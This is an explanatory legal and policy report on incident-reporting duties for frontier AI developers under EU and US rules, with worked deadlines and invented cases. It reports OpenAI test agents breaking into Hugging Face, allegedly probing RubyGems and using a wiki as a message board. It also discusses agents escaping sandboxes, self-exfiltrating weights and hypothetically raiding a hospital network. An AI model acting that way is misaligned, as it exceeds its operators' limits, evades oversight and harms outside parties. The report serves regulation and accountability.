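# Serious-incident tracking and reporting by frontier AI developers

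## What is incident reporting for, and which AI developers does it bind?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that pursue a goal without step-by-step instruction, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Lawyers disagreed over whether any law required OpenAI to report the break-in. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought the US state laws arguably did not. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, held that the EU AI Act did.

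Incident reporting means telling someone outside an organisation, usually a public authority, that something has gone wrong. Airlines and drug makers have been legally required to do this for decades. Such duties are new for developers of the most capable AI models. The EU's began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's begin at the start of 2027.

The argument for mandatory reporting begins with the fact that companies understand their models and the risks far better than governments do, as Arnold and Llerena point out, and may be reluctant to disclose serious events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) similarly finds that the major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

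### The basic terms

An AI *model* is the trained core that turns an input into an output. An AI *system* is the model together with the software that fits it for some job. The model is like an engine, and the system is like a delivery van built around it. One company can build the engine, a second can build the van, and a courier firm can buy the van and use it for deliveries.

An agent is a system in this sense. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined an agent in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* as typically consisting of at least one model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and lets it act.

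The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models apply whether a company supplies its model by itself or inside a system or product, according to the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. The preamble covers incidents that arise from the model's use as well as its development. A developer may therefore have to report an incident that happened while someone was using another company's product built on its model.

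In EU law, a *provider* is the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market. The engine maker and the van maker are both providers, each of its own product. The courier firm is a *deployer* because it uses the system in its work. American statutes say "developer" where the EU says provider, and SB 53 also uses "deploy" differently. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, whereas in EU usage the deployer is the customer. These parties have not settled who does what when something goes wrong. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants, still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

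A model is in *internal use* when its developer uses it before release, and *release* is when outsiders can get access to it. Under California law, a developer that gives a model to an outside party mainly for development or evaluation has not yet deployed it.

A model can cause harm outside the company before it is released. Arnold and Llerena expect this to matter more over time. They argue that developers will probably be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and that internal versions will often be more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

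Suppose that the engine sometimes surges when the driver has not touched the pedal. The fault is a *hazard*, a condition that could cause harm, whether or not it has yet. If a van lurches towards a crossing and the driver stops just short of a pedestrian, that is a *near miss*. If the van hits the pedestrian, it is an *incident*.

For AI, the last boundary differs between sets of rules. The federal guidance uses the term *control incident* for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected. By that standard, a van that drives itself out of the yard onto an empty road is an incident. Most events listed in the three state laws, by contrast, involve actual harm.

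"AI incident" can also mean an attack on an AI system. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its data is the target. The same event can be a control incident for one company and a cybersecurity incident for another. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, a company that an agent breaks into has the same duties to notify people of a data breach as it would after any other intrusion, but the legal position of the company behind the agent is less clear.

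### What a report is for

When the engine maker learns that its engines surge, a report could warn people who are near the vans today, let rival engine makers check their own designs for the same fault, and allow outsiders to establish whether the maker had behaved properly. These three purposes (warning, learning and accountability) call for rather different reports, even though they all sound like arguments for more transparency in general.

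Speed matters far more than detail in a warning. People can act on "Some vans may surge, park them" without knowing the cause. The California Legislature had warnings in mind when it wrote that public authorities should hear promptly of ongoing and emerging risks. A warning also has to reach the people in danger, which conflicts with secrecy. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that telling the state about an incident is not the same as telling the public.

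A notice that describes a fault in too much detail may help someone exploit it. California's Legislature justified keeping incident reports out of public records by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response. This is a good reason to leave technical details out of a public notice, but a weaker reason not to tell a company that its own systems are at risk.

Learning from an incident requires nearly the opposite. A rival engine maker can do little with the news that a van surged; its engineers need the temperature, the load, the fuel mixture and the history of the part. Arnold and Llerena collect the equivalent questions about the Hugging Face breach, several of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. These include what instructions and incentives the agents had, how far the models differed from the public versions, how much time and effort it took to stop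 them, and whether the developer had seen anything similar before. Nobody can answer these questions properly on the first day, and a rule that required it would pull engineers away from containing the incident.

Near misses are also useful for learning because they can expose a weakness before it causes harm. The federal guidance defines them for much the same reason. Covering more events, however, takes more staff time and gives agencies more trivial reports to read. A spokesperson for the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives California's reports, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Arnold and Llerena, by contrast, say the law can cover more kinds of event if each report requires little information.

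Learning from incidents requires both disclosure and confidentiality. Other companies need the technical details of an incident but seldom the name of the company involved, and a developer will write more freely if its competitors cannot read its trade secrets. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws let companies anonymise and combine their reports. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated yearly summary. But a summary can be too aggregated to be useful to engineers. For example, "two engines surged this year" would protect every company but teach an engineer almost nothing.

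If incident reporting is meant to hold companies accountable, the reports have to include names. Someone has to establish who knew of the fault, when they knew, and what they did next, and must be able to check the company's answers against its records. This can take months and requires powers that a reporting form does not provide, which is why Arnold and Llerena want authorities to be able to investigate. The public may also need to see the findings if customers and voters are to judge the company.

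Accountability can undermine the other two purposes. An engine maker that expects its report to be used against it in court will let its lawyers write it. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with voluntary disclosure, where companies that offer information face more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet. They also identify a subtler problem in badly drafted reporting duties. If a company must report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and no rule says how thorough the assessment must be, the company has an incentive to make it less thorough.

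Reporting can be split by stage or by audience. Arnold and Llerena propose that a company file a simple notice when a fuller account would interfere with the response, then provide the details once it has dealt with the event. They would reserve the fastest reporting for the few severe cases that need law enforcement or other emergency help. NIST, NSA and CISA instead split reporting by audience, with separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public.

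California's design mixes these purposes oddly. The ordinary report is brief, as a warning would be, but it goes to a state office and is exempt from the public records law. Incidents that put lives at immediate risk have a faster reporting route, and the state may pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. How much anyone outside the developer learns therefore depends heavily on what officials do with a short report.

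### Who has to report

Lawmakers have mostly decided which developers to bind by measuring training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The rules apply to developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount.

The EU AI Act places the reporting duty on providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, its class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, but a provider can argue that its model does not belong, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold.

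California, New York and Illinois set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 operations, and call a company that trains a model above it a *frontier developer*. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days and the states' in about 116.

The count includes operations used in later work on the model. A company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning has made a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Under SB 53, a company also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

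The states also define a *large* frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. This threshold decides who carries the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework or, in New York, registering with the state. The duty to report incidents is broader. California's SB 53 places it on every frontier developer, as the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill also says, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reads New York's law the same way. People often miss this distinction. The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, describes the RAISE Act as a law for companies above $500 million, and KQED writes that California's law obliges "the largest developers" to report.

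Suppose a company earns $2 billion a year and its largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. If it sells in the EU, the European presumption covers it, but the state laws do not, whatever its revenue. A start-up with a model of 2 × 10^26 operations and revenue of $50 million must report critical safety incidents to California, but it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it fails to, because those penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

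New York's act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate wholly or partly in the state, so a company cannot avoid it just by moving its head office elsewhere. The act exempts certain university research.

Compute is a convenient but crude test. A developer can usually estimate it before training starts, but it gives only some indication of how much harm a model could do and doesn't show how the model will behave in use. The California Legislature wanted to follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, but acknowledged in the same findings that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too. SB 53 therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company is over the threshold,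 though at present they would often have to rely on the developer's word.

At federal level there is no such line, because no comprehensive AI statute existed as of 2 December 2026, when Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described the states as filling the gap. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary. It addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and it may also apply to deployers. (It writes "super intelligence" where others write "artificial intelligence", after an executive order that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes.)

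Congress could still change which rules apply. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold and in its original form would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors released a summary on 19 November under which more protective state laws would remain in force.

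The European duties apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before the duties began into line. New York's reports will go to DIGIT, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The table shows the position as of 2 December 2026.

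| Regime | Authority | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office of the European Commission | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Cal OES | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | DIGIT | Not yet in force; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Illinois state authorities | Not yet in force; starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| US federal *Key Practices* | NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary; published 16 October 2026 |

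## What counts as a serious incident under the EU AI Act?

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
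- serious harm to property or the environment

All four are outcomes, so if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and the user ignores it, no serious incident has occurred, however bad the advice was. For developers of the most capable models, though, the word "system" causes the most difficulty.

### A definition for systems, a duty for models

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system, not of a model. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* acknowledges this mismatch, though it explains a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems such as hiring or credit-scoring software.

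The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap in one paragraph. The AI Office treats as serious any incident or malfunction of a model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the four harms. This is in effect the Act's definition with "system" replaced by "model". The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that prefers another reading should expect to defend it.

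The substitution creates a new problem, because it is unclear what it means for a general-purpose model to malfunction. Under the draft guidance, a system malfunctions when it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance its provider stated for its intended purpose. Hiring software has an intended purpose, but a general-purpose model can write a sonnet or debug a payroll program, and its provider is unlikely to have stated an expected performance for most of what customers do with it. A provider could rely on the word "incident" instead, but the Act doesn't define that either. The Commission gives the same examples for both words, including misclassifications, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour", and advises against strictly distinguishing them.

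The Code of Practice largely avoids the problem. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with these models, commits signatories to report when the "involvement of their model" directly or indirectly led to a listed harm. A model can be involved in a harm while working as its developer intended, for example by writing code that a criminal uses to destroy a factory's machines. On its face, the Code therefore covers more incidents than the guidelines do. A provider could object that, under the chapter's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict.

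### How far does "indirectly" reach?

The draft guidance defines a serious incident in far more detail than the guidelines for models do, but it expressly excludes Article 55. The Commission published it in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. The final version was due during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026. The reporting duty for high-risk systems does not begin until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

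The Commission issued a reporting template for general-purpose AI models on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The template's fields follow the Code. To decide whether an event counts as a serious incident, a provider still has to rely on the one paragraph in the guidelines, the Code, and whatever it can borrow from the draft on high-risk systems.

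That draft uses a "but-for" test of causation, under which an incident caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The incident can still count as a cause when a human decision comes between it and the harm. One of the Commission's examples of indirect causation is a system that misreads a medical image, after which a physician chooses the wrong treatment.

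Suppose a software company uses another company's model to build a tool for writing hospital discharge letters. The model changes a dose of 1 milligram to 10, a nurse follows the letter, and the patient ends up back in hospital. Without the wrong figure the patient would have stayed at home, so the model's error led to the harm, even though it passed through a tool, a letter and a nurse. Now suppose the model wrote the right dose but the tool's formatting step moved the decimal point. Only the tool malfunctioned, so the model's provider has a good argument that it has nothing to report. A Code signatory could argue the same, although the word "involvement" makes that argument weaker.

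The Commission would count harm as a serious incident only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This limit probably excludes less for general-purpose models, because their providers can foresee a great many uses.

Under the draft guidance, providers must report a serious incident even if the causal link is only likely. Code signatories must report if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to the harm. They also recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier to report on a suspicion.

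### How bad does the harm have to be?

The Commission's draft guidance sets a fairly low bar for harm to health. Its list, which borrows from medical device guidance, includes any condition that puts a person in hospital or prolongs their stay, temporary impairment of a bodily function, and psychological illness that interferes with daily life.

The threshold for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. If a faulty AI controller blacked out a city for a weekend, the disruption would be serious but not irreversible. It would count if the fault wrecked a substation that takes years to replace, contaminated the water supply or destroyed patient records that nobody can restore. Most outages would therefore fall outside this category, though one that killed someone would qualify under the category for deaths. If a provider can't yet tell whether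 a disruption is irreversible, the Commission still wants an initial report. The NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law, is broader and requires operators of important services to report incidents that are merely capable of causing severe disruption.

The Commission's interpretation departs most from the Act's wording in its treatment of fundamental rights. The Act does not require an infringement of these rights to be serious, but the Commission would limit reports to infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU Charter "on a large scale". It argues that authorities could otherwise receive a flow of reports that need no action. This concern is reasonable, but EU legislators included "serious" in the other three items on the list and not in this one, and a court might consider the omission deliberate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD),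 whose framework the Commission tries to follow where it can, does include the word in its definition. The large-scale requirement is also hard to reconcile with one of the Commission's examples of indirect harm, in which one person is denied a loan because of a faulty credit score.

Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission also considers the property's cultural value, people's livelihoods and whether the owner can restore the property. For environmental damage, it considers extent, duration and reversibility.

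How much of this applies to models is unsettled. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a commentary from before the Act was final, raised the difficulty of judging seriousness uniformly. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, the law was still not entirely clear in September 2026 about how severe an incident had to be.

### Stolen weights and other security breaches

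A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. The Act's list of harms does not include their theft, even though anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer.

In addition to the Act's four harms, signatories of the Code commit to reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach". This includes cyberattacks and the *exfiltration* of model weights, which means getting them out of secure storage. The Code's glossary counts it as exfiltration if an unauthorised person gains access to the stored weights, or if the model itself does, which is why the Code writes "(self-)exfiltration". The glossary does not define a serious breach, so signatories have to judge for themselves whether a lesser intrusion counts.

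The European Commission also adopts the Code's category in its guidelines. It reasons that the reporting duty covers breaches because they may affect two other duties in Article 55, which are to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. It does not claim that a breach is one of the four harms.

This reading has some support. Article 3(49) is about systems, so a court might not treat its list as complete for models. It would also be odd if a company had to secure its weights but did not have to report losing them. On the other hand, the legislators could have listed security breaches and did not. They also put the duties to mitigate risk and secure the model in separate points from the duty to report.

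The dispute matters less for companies that have signed the Code, since the Commission will mainly check whether they follow it. A company that has not signed must show its compliance another way, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. Such a company has more reason to challenge the Commission's reading in court.

The guidelines and the Code describe breaches differently, which matters for agents. The guidelines cover breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which mainly suggests an attack on the developer. The Code covers breaches that the model's involvement led to, which more clearly includes a model attacking somebody else, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

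### Four invented cases

A man talks to a chatbot for hours every night over four months and then dies by suicide. In the logs, the chatbot repeatedly endorses his belief that he was a burden to his family. Death is a listed harm, so whether this is a serious incident depends on whether the chatbot caused it. None of the Commission's examples of indirect harm ends with the victim's own act, but such cases are not excluded by the but-for test, and a provider can foresee that lonely people will confide in a chatbot. Nobody can be sure that he would have lived without the chatbot, but logs like these should be enough for a reasonable suspicion, so a Code signatory should report the death. It would not have to report the death if he had mostly used the chatbot for something unrelated, such as finding recipes.

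A model's developer has the logs if it also runs the chatbot. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office then supervises both. If another company runs the chatbot, the developer may first hear of the death from a newspaper and have to ask that company what happened.

If an intruder copies a model's weights but makes no known use of them, a Code signatory must report the theft, and under the Commission's guidelines so must developers that have not signed. On the text of the Act alone, the theft probably does not qualify as a serious incident. The closest of the four listed harms is serious harm to property, but the developer still has its own copy and can use it as before. If the thief later uses the model to permanently destroy a hospital's patient records, the theft has indirectly led to a listed harm. A report at that point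 is too late to serve as a warning, which is the best practical argument for the Commission's reading. The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run, so the same reasoning could apply to a theft before release, subject to the Act's exemption for research and testing.

The hiring case is harder. A recruitment company uses a general-purpose model to build software that screens CVs. Over a year, the software ranks 40,000 applicants and marks down women, and employers interview only those ranked near the top. The harm itself almost certainly qualifies, because the Commission's draft guidance lists a recruitment system that excludes people by gender as a reportable infringement and treats an employer's reliance on the software's first check as indirect causation.

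It is arguable whether the model's provider has to report this. If the model marks down the same CVs when the instructions are neutral, the fault is in the model and the provider should report. If the recruitment company told the model to reward unbroken careers, the provider can argue that its model worked properly, though this defence is weaker under the Code. The provider may also see only individual requests, not the pattern across 40,000 applicants. The Act classes employment as a high-risk use, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, so the recruitment company will have its own reporting duty, but only from 2 December 2027.

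Finally, an operator confines an agent to an internal network, but the agent goes onto the internet anyway, reads a dozen public web pages and stops. This is not a serious incident, because it causes none of the four harms and no serious security breach. At most it is a near miss, which Code signatories have to report only as background to a serious incident. Under the US federal guidance, the same event could be a control incident. Under the EU rules, it would be a serious incident if the agent copied its own weights to an outside server, and could be one if the agent broke into another company's systems, even if it did no further damage there.

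Herbosch considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable can also depend on disputed facts, as in a case from September 2026. Independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. The event resembles the agent that read public web pages if OpenAI is right, but is closer to a security breach if the researchers are. Even then, a failed attempt might be only a near miss.

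Euractiv wrote that OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems, and took this as a sign that the company may read "serious incident" narrowly. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. Euractiv wrote that it had not, but ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) says that a Commission spokesman discussing the wiki confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from the company.

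## What must a provider in the EU track and report, and by when?

A provider's duties after a serious incident come from Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which sets no deadline in days. As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the article requires a provider to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

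Providers have to start keeping track before an incident occurs. Signatories to the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice accept that information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of the harm. For example, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have the logs from an incident it learns of 40 days later.

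Documenting means making a record that someone else can check later. The AI Office can ask for documents long after it receives the first report.

Incident reports cover the remedy as well as the event. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman discussing OpenAI's report on its agents' use of a German wiki said the Act requires such notifications to be precise and faithful about the measures they propose, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*.

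The phrase "without undue delay" leaves the most room for argument. *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, in the EU AI Act's preamble, applies it to tracking incidents as well as reporting them. A provider that reports an incident the day after learning of it, but took months to look for it, might therefore still be at fault. Only Commitment 9 of the Code sets numerical deadlines. It also commits signatories to provide staff and money in proportion to the severity of the incident and their model's part in it.

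### Finding out about an incident

Under Measure 9.1 of the Code, signatories commit to checking outside sources for incidents, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also commit to helping users, companies that build on the model and other third parties report incidents to the provider or directly to the authorities, by telling them about any direct reporting channels. Outside reports are useful because a model's provider may see only requests and replies, while a hospital that uses a product built on the model sees what happened to the patient.

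The Code's wording is looser on *post-market monitoring*, which means watching a model from its market release until its retirement. Signatories only have to "consider" the Code's example methods for this when they track incidents. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed with signatories how information on real-world use could support this monitoring and add to the tests that developers run before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

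Monitoring of this kind starts too late for some incidents. Commitment 9 covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development, but a model in internal use has no customers to complain, and news reports will not help until the harm has reached somebody outside the company. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that OpenAI said it learned of the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, although the agents were taking part in OpenAI's own test. A signatory therefore also needs some way to monitor its unreleased models, and Measure 9.1 gives little detail on how.

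### What the report contains

The Commission's reporting template of 4 November 2025 is meant to make reports consistent and transparent and to help providers keep to the Code, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The template's fields follow the nine items listed in Measure 9.2.

The provider reports the incident's start and end dates, or its best estimates of them. It describes the harm, the person or group harmed, and the chain of events that led to the harm. It names the model and describes the available material on the model's involvement, which in practice will often mean logs. It also reports what it has done and intends to do in response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. For example, it might suggest that the AI Office alert other companies with the same product.

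Those seven items make up the first report, and the other two can follow later. One is a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs and other factors that produced them, and any failure of the measures meant to limit the risk. The other is any related pattern the provider has found through monitoring, including data on near misses. The first report can therefore serve as a warning, but most of what another engineer could learn from comes weeks or months later.

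A provider has to supply the information only to the best of its knowledge, and it records in the report anything it doesn't yet know. The amount of detail should suit the severity of the incident, and the provider redacts whatever other EU law requires it to.

act legal remarks that one would expect the template to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that it has none. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems does have one. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) lets a company mark its report as initial, follow-up, final, or initial and final combined.

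With the template, the Commission repeated the Code's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to data protection law, where reporting a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. The statement means that filing a report should not be treated as a confession, but it does not promise that the AI Office will ignore evidence in the report, such as a description of warnings that went unread for three months. The Act's confidentiality rules give providers some protection, because they apply to whatever providers send the AI Office under the Code.

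### The deadlines

Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm. The table compares the Code's deadlines with those in Article 73, which sets a separate duty for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a practical guide, summarises Article 73.

| What happened | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
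| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

A provider has two days to report a damaged power grid and ten to report a death. This order seems odd, but it makes more sense if the deadlines reflect how much harm an authority can still prevent. A fault that wrecked one substation may wreck another the next day, and a grid operator can act on a warning at once. The same could be true of a fault that killed someone, so this is only a partial explanation.

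The deadlines under the Code and Article 73 also start at different moments. A signatory of the Code counts from the day it becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. Under Article 73, the maximum period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident itself, but the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. A maker of hiring software could therefore use up most of its 15 days working out whether its product was responsible. Article 73 reports also go to a different body, the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened.

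The Article 73 deadlines do not apply yet. An earlier European Commission document gave 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 as the starting dates for most of the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment, postponed those dates to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, as HSF Kramer points out. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* recommends that a company that will have reporting duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models align its two reporting processes where it can.

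After the first report, a signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for adopting these measures. The provider initially decides when it has done enough, although the AI Office can disagree. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the provider may put them in one report, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first incident.

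There is a general exception to the deadlines for first reports in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define.

Under Measure 9.4, signatories keep incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. They keep the model's technical documentation for at least ten years after release. If a model was released in 2026 and involved in an incident that year, the provider could delete the incident file in 2031 but would keep the technical documentation until at least 2036.

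### An invented incident, day by day

Suppose a software company sells a purchasing agent built on another company's model, and the model's provider has signed the Code. On Monday 1 March 2027, while comparing prices, the agent enters a hospital's network without permission and begins to copy patient records. The hospital notices the intrusion at 10 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March and blocks the agent's access.

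On Thursday 4 March the hospital writes to the provider's complaints address, naming the model the intruder appeared to be running on. A support worker files the message. A security engineer reads it on Monday 8 March, finds matching activity and concludes that the hospital is probably right. On Friday 12 March a full review of the logs confirms it.

If this is a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider must report it within five days of "becoming aware" of its model's involvement, but there are three dates on which that might have happened.

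| Start of the five days | Why this date | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March | The provider had received the hospital's message | Tuesday 9 March |
| Monday 8 March | An engineer had good reason to suspect the model | Saturday 13 March |
| Friday 12 March | The log review confirmed the model's involvement | Wednesday 17 March |

The last date is the hardest to defend. Signatories have to report when they suspect with reasonable likelihood that their model led to the harm, and this requirement would mean very little if they could always wait for proof. HSF Kramer explains that the deadline under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly runs from awareness of a breach, not from the end of the investigation.

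Choosing between 4 and 8 March is harder. The provider could argue that one unverified message from a stranger did not make it aware of an incident, particularly if it receives many false complaints. The AI Office could answer that a provider should not get four extra days because it was slow to read its messages, especially when the Code commits it to helping outsiders report. Either argument is possible because the Code does not define awareness.

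The draft form for high-risk systems is weak evidence for 8 March. It has separate fields for when the company detected the incident and for the "awareness date of reportability", so the European Commission evidently accepts that a company can notice an event before realising that it must report it. Taken too far, however, this reading would let a company postpone the deadline by prolonging its legal review. The form also does not cover general-purpose models.

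On balance, 8 March seems the better date, because that is when someone at the company could first judge whether the claim was likely to be true. A cautious provider would still file by 9 March. Filing early has little downside, because the provider can leave gaps in the first report and fill them later.

Suppose the provider files its initial report on 11 March, before it finishes the log review. The report is two days late if the period began on 4 March and on time if it began on 8 March. The first intermediate report is due by 8 April. If the provider files it that day, the second is due by 6 May. On 14 May the provider finishes correcting the model and assessing the remaining risk, and treats the incident as resolved. Its final report is due by 13 July 2027. It must keep any document it writes on 13 July 2027 until at least 13 July 2032.

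The deadline becomes less clear if the hospital discovers on Monday 15 March that the agent also destroyed records that nobody can restore, seriously and irreversibly disrupting the hospital's work. The incident now belongs in the two-day category. Under a literal reading of the Code, the two-day period still runs from when the provider became aware of the model's involvement. A provider that became aware on 8 March would therefore have missed the deadline on 10 March, five days before anyone knew of the damage. The sensible reading is that a new two-day period begins on 15 March and ends on 17 March. The exception for exceptional circumstances might lead to the same result.

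### Reports to other authorities

The hospital has its own, shorter deadlines. Under the GDPR, an organisation that controls personal data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, which in this example means by 10 a.m. on Saturday 6 March. If the NIS2 Directive covers the hospital and the incident is significant, the hospital must also submit an early warning within 24 hours (by Thursday morning), a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Two other authorities could therefore know of the break-in before the AI Office does.

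These duties apply even though the intruder was an agent because, as HSF Kramer notes, the GDPR defines a personal data breach by the security failure and its consequences. The hospital will still have to answer questions about its own security.

A provider is sometimes the victim of the incident it has to report. If an intruder copied both its model's weights and its customers' conversations, a provider that had signed the Code would have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority and five days to notify the AI Office. The two reports would differ because the data protection authority needs to know whose data was copied, while the AI Office needs to know what someone could do with the model.

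Banks and other financial firms in the EU must already report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. To limit duplication, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems would require them to file a further AI Act report only for incidents that involve fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Commitment 9 has no similar exemption for the provider of a model that a bank uses.

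### Providers that have not signed, and what happens to those that do not report

A provider that hasn't signed the Code has the same legal duty to track, document and report, but the Code's deadlines do not bind it. It will need its own procedure and a reason for its deadlines. If it took 30 days to report a death, for example, it would have to explain why it needed more than the 10 days signatories have. It can also use the Commission's template, which Digital Policy Alert says can be used to show compliance with Article 55(1)(c) itself.

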